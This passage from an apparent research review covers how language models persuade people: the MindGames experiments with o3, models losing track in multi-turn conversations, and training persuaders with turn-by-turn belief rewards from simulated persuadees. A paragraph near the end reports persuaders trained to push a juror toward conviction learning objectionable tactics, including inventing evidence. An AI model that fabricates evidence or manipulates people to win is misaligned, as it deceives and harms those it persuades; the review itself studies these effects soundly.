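| Bot | 29% | 6% | 22% | 65% | 4.7 |
| People with assigned values | 34% | 51% | 35% | 66% | 0.4 |
| People with their own values | 37% | 43% | 54% | 94% | 0.6 |

Against the bot, o3 did ask questions, but it made little use of the answers. It told the bot 5.3 facts per game, compared with 2.5 for human persuaders. Moore and colleagues worked out how often a persuader would win by revealing n facts at random, with repeats allowed:

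chance of winning = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2 × (6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance that neither harmful fact comes out, and the bracket is the chance that both useful ones then do. This random persuader's chance of winning peaks at 7.5% with six facts and is 7.4% with five, so a model that won 6% of games with about five facts did no better. The researchers caution that poor multi-step planning or a poor match with such an unhelpful bot could also explain the failure.

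With people instead of the bot, o3 almost stopped asking questions and won far more often. It clearly did not need the questions, though its lead over human persuaders in the hidden games was not significant. People volunteer information that the bot kept to itself. For example, a person who asks what a plan would do for technological progress has already shown a preference. But this explains only part of the improvement. The researchers calculated that, given the same facts, the bot would have sided with o3 in only 2% of the hidden games with assigned values, whereas o3 actually won 51%. Some people probably went along because o3's proposal suited them equally well. Others may have changed what they valued, as when o3 argued that tight safety controls often hide problems.

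So o3 persuaded people mostly by telling them a lot, without asking what they believed, as the volume view would predict. But the last row of the table shows that o3 won 94% of games when it had people's real preferences from the start, instead of 43%. A profile might add little elsewhere because a model soon learns the same things in conversation, but in MindGames o3 did not seek out this information, even though having it helped a lot.

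This comparison is between 18 games and 23 games. The researchers dropped 224 of the 422 games in that experiment because the target's first choice didn't match their stated values, and the gap was no longer significant under looser exclusion rules. The game is also designed so that the target's preferences decide the outcome, unlike a debate about facial recognition. o3 dates from early 2025, so newer models may ask more questions.

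### Losing hold of earlier replies

Even a model that answers each message well can lose track of what came before. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested 15 models on six kinds of task and found that performance fell by 39% on average when users gave their instructions piece by piece instead of all at once.

Newer models have the same problem. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, tested eight, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 414 tasks in coding, mathematics, database queries and using software tools. Average accuracy was 91.7% when the whole task came in one message and 55.4% when it was spread over several. Adding two clarifying messages that didn't change the task lowered accuracy to 51.0%. When the user proposed a change and then withdrew it, accuracy fell to 47.4%, and the new errors often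 contained the withdrawn idea. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) reports performance drops of up to about 30% when users change what they want partway through.

The withdrawn idea has a counterpart in persuasion. Suppose the woman in Leeds says her husband complains about the cost of the cameras, but she doesn't mind it. A model that treats everything she mentions as an objection she holds will address the cost in its next message.

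It is uncertain how far these results apply to persuasion. In these tasks, one wrong detail makes the final answer wrong, while a persuader can miss a detail and still do well. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models keep their abilities but misjudge what the user means. If so, the problem is closer to the one a persuader faces, because misjudging what someone means can lead a persuader to choose the wrong argument.

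The decline isn't universal either. In *PASK* (2026), which followed models over up to 60 turns of assistance, Gemini-3-Flash's score rose from 85.6 in the first four turns to 89.2 in turns 9 to 12, while GPT-5-Mini's fell from 86.7 to 70.3 over the longer run. Training can also remove much of the weakness. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small open models to answer a request given in pieces as they would have answered the complete request, and the models recovered 92% to 100% of their single-message performance.

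### Training against simulated persuadees

Training might do the same for adaptation in persuasion. A simulated persuadee costs much less than the human ratings behind the Levers reward model, and researchers can inspect its internal probabilities, which they can't do with a person.

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, used this to reward a persuader turn by turn. The persuadee was Qwen3-14B, an open language model given a profile with one of four reasons to resist: a firm belief, a threat to its identity, a dislike of pressure, or mixed feelings. It was instructed to push back when the persuader pressed too hard or repeated itself. The persuader was the smaller Qwen3-4B, which could see only the conversation.

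After every reply, the researchers copied the conversation and put three yes-or-no questions to the copy, including whether it felt more open to the proposal than before. Each score was the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no", and B is the average of the three. The reward for turn t was

reward = (Bₜ − Bₜ₋₁) / 2

A persuader therefore gets no reward for a persuadee who was receptive from the start. The rewards over a conversation add up to half the difference between the final and the initial B, so moving the persuadee back and forth gains nothing. A further reward at the end depended mainly on whether the persuadee accepted, which stopped the persuader from endlessly making the persuadee feel better without asking for a decision.

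The trained persuader won full acceptance in 52.5% of 120 new scenarios, compared with 35.8% for the best version trained without the turn-by-turn reward and 25.8% for the best untrained model in a group that included GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5. Outright rejections were about equally rare for every persuader. Fewer of the trained persuader's conversations ended without a decision, so part of what it learned may have been how to get a final answer. The gain carried over when other language models played the persuadee.

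Training against varied listeners may teach adaptation more directly. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), persuaders trained on a mixture of simulated listeners changed beliefs more than those trained only on perfectly rational ones. Case studies suggest that the persuaders trained on the mixture learned to anticipate counterarguments and to use weak evidence more carefully.

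Han and colleagues instead trained a separate model, Qwen3-4B, to guess the client's profile from the conversation so far, rewarding guesses close to the real one. Giving these guesses to the persuader raised effect scores by an average of 9.1% across the two persuaders tested, about half the gain from the true profile. The guesses weren't very accurate. On a similarity scale up to 100, they scored about 52 in debates, while a profile chosen to be as unlike the client as possible scored 47. Some of the benefit may not depend on accuracy, since the deliberately wrong profile gave DeepSeek-v3.2 about a third of the true profile's gain in debates, though it slightly hurt its performance in everyday requests.

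Models rewarded for changing beliefs can also learn things other than adaptation. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes persuaders that acted as prosecutors in cases from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court, and were rewarded only for moving a juror toward conviction. Training made them more likely to use several kinds of objectionable strategies, including inventing evidence.

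All these gains come from simulated persuadees, and some will probably be smaller with people. Ordinary language models playing the persuadee respond to repetition alone and, as Jaipersaud and colleagues found, tend to give in at the end. Explicit rules about resistance, like those Liu and colleagues wrote, should make repetition less effective, but a persuader can then learn the rules instead of learning about people. In live conversations with humans, the clearest gain from training still comes from the Levers reward model.

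### Why the contributions need not add up

If training improves adaptation, there is no single answer to how much of a persuader's power comes from each. In the example with three reasons for opposing facial recognition, addressing the right reason moved a person 10 points, and addressing a wrong one moved them 2. Suppose training only teaches the persuader to read replies better, so that it finds the right reason 80% of the time instead of 60%.

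| | No replies | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.0 | 6.8 |
| After training | 6.0 | 8.4 |

Access to replies and training together add 2.4 points, and the share due to each depends on which comes first. If the persuader gets replies first, they add 0.8 points and training adds the other 1.6. If training comes first, it adds nothing and replies add all 2.4. An experiment on an untrained model would show that replies add little, while one comparing trained and untrained models in live conversation would show that training adds most of the gain.

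Training that makes a model more agreeable could instead make it less persuasive with replies than without them, as may have happened to GPT-4o in some of the debates. To measure how training and replies interact, researchers would need to test a trained and an untrained persuader, each with both its own persuadee and a yoked one. The Levers comparison of persuaders with and without a reward model tested them only with their own persuadees.
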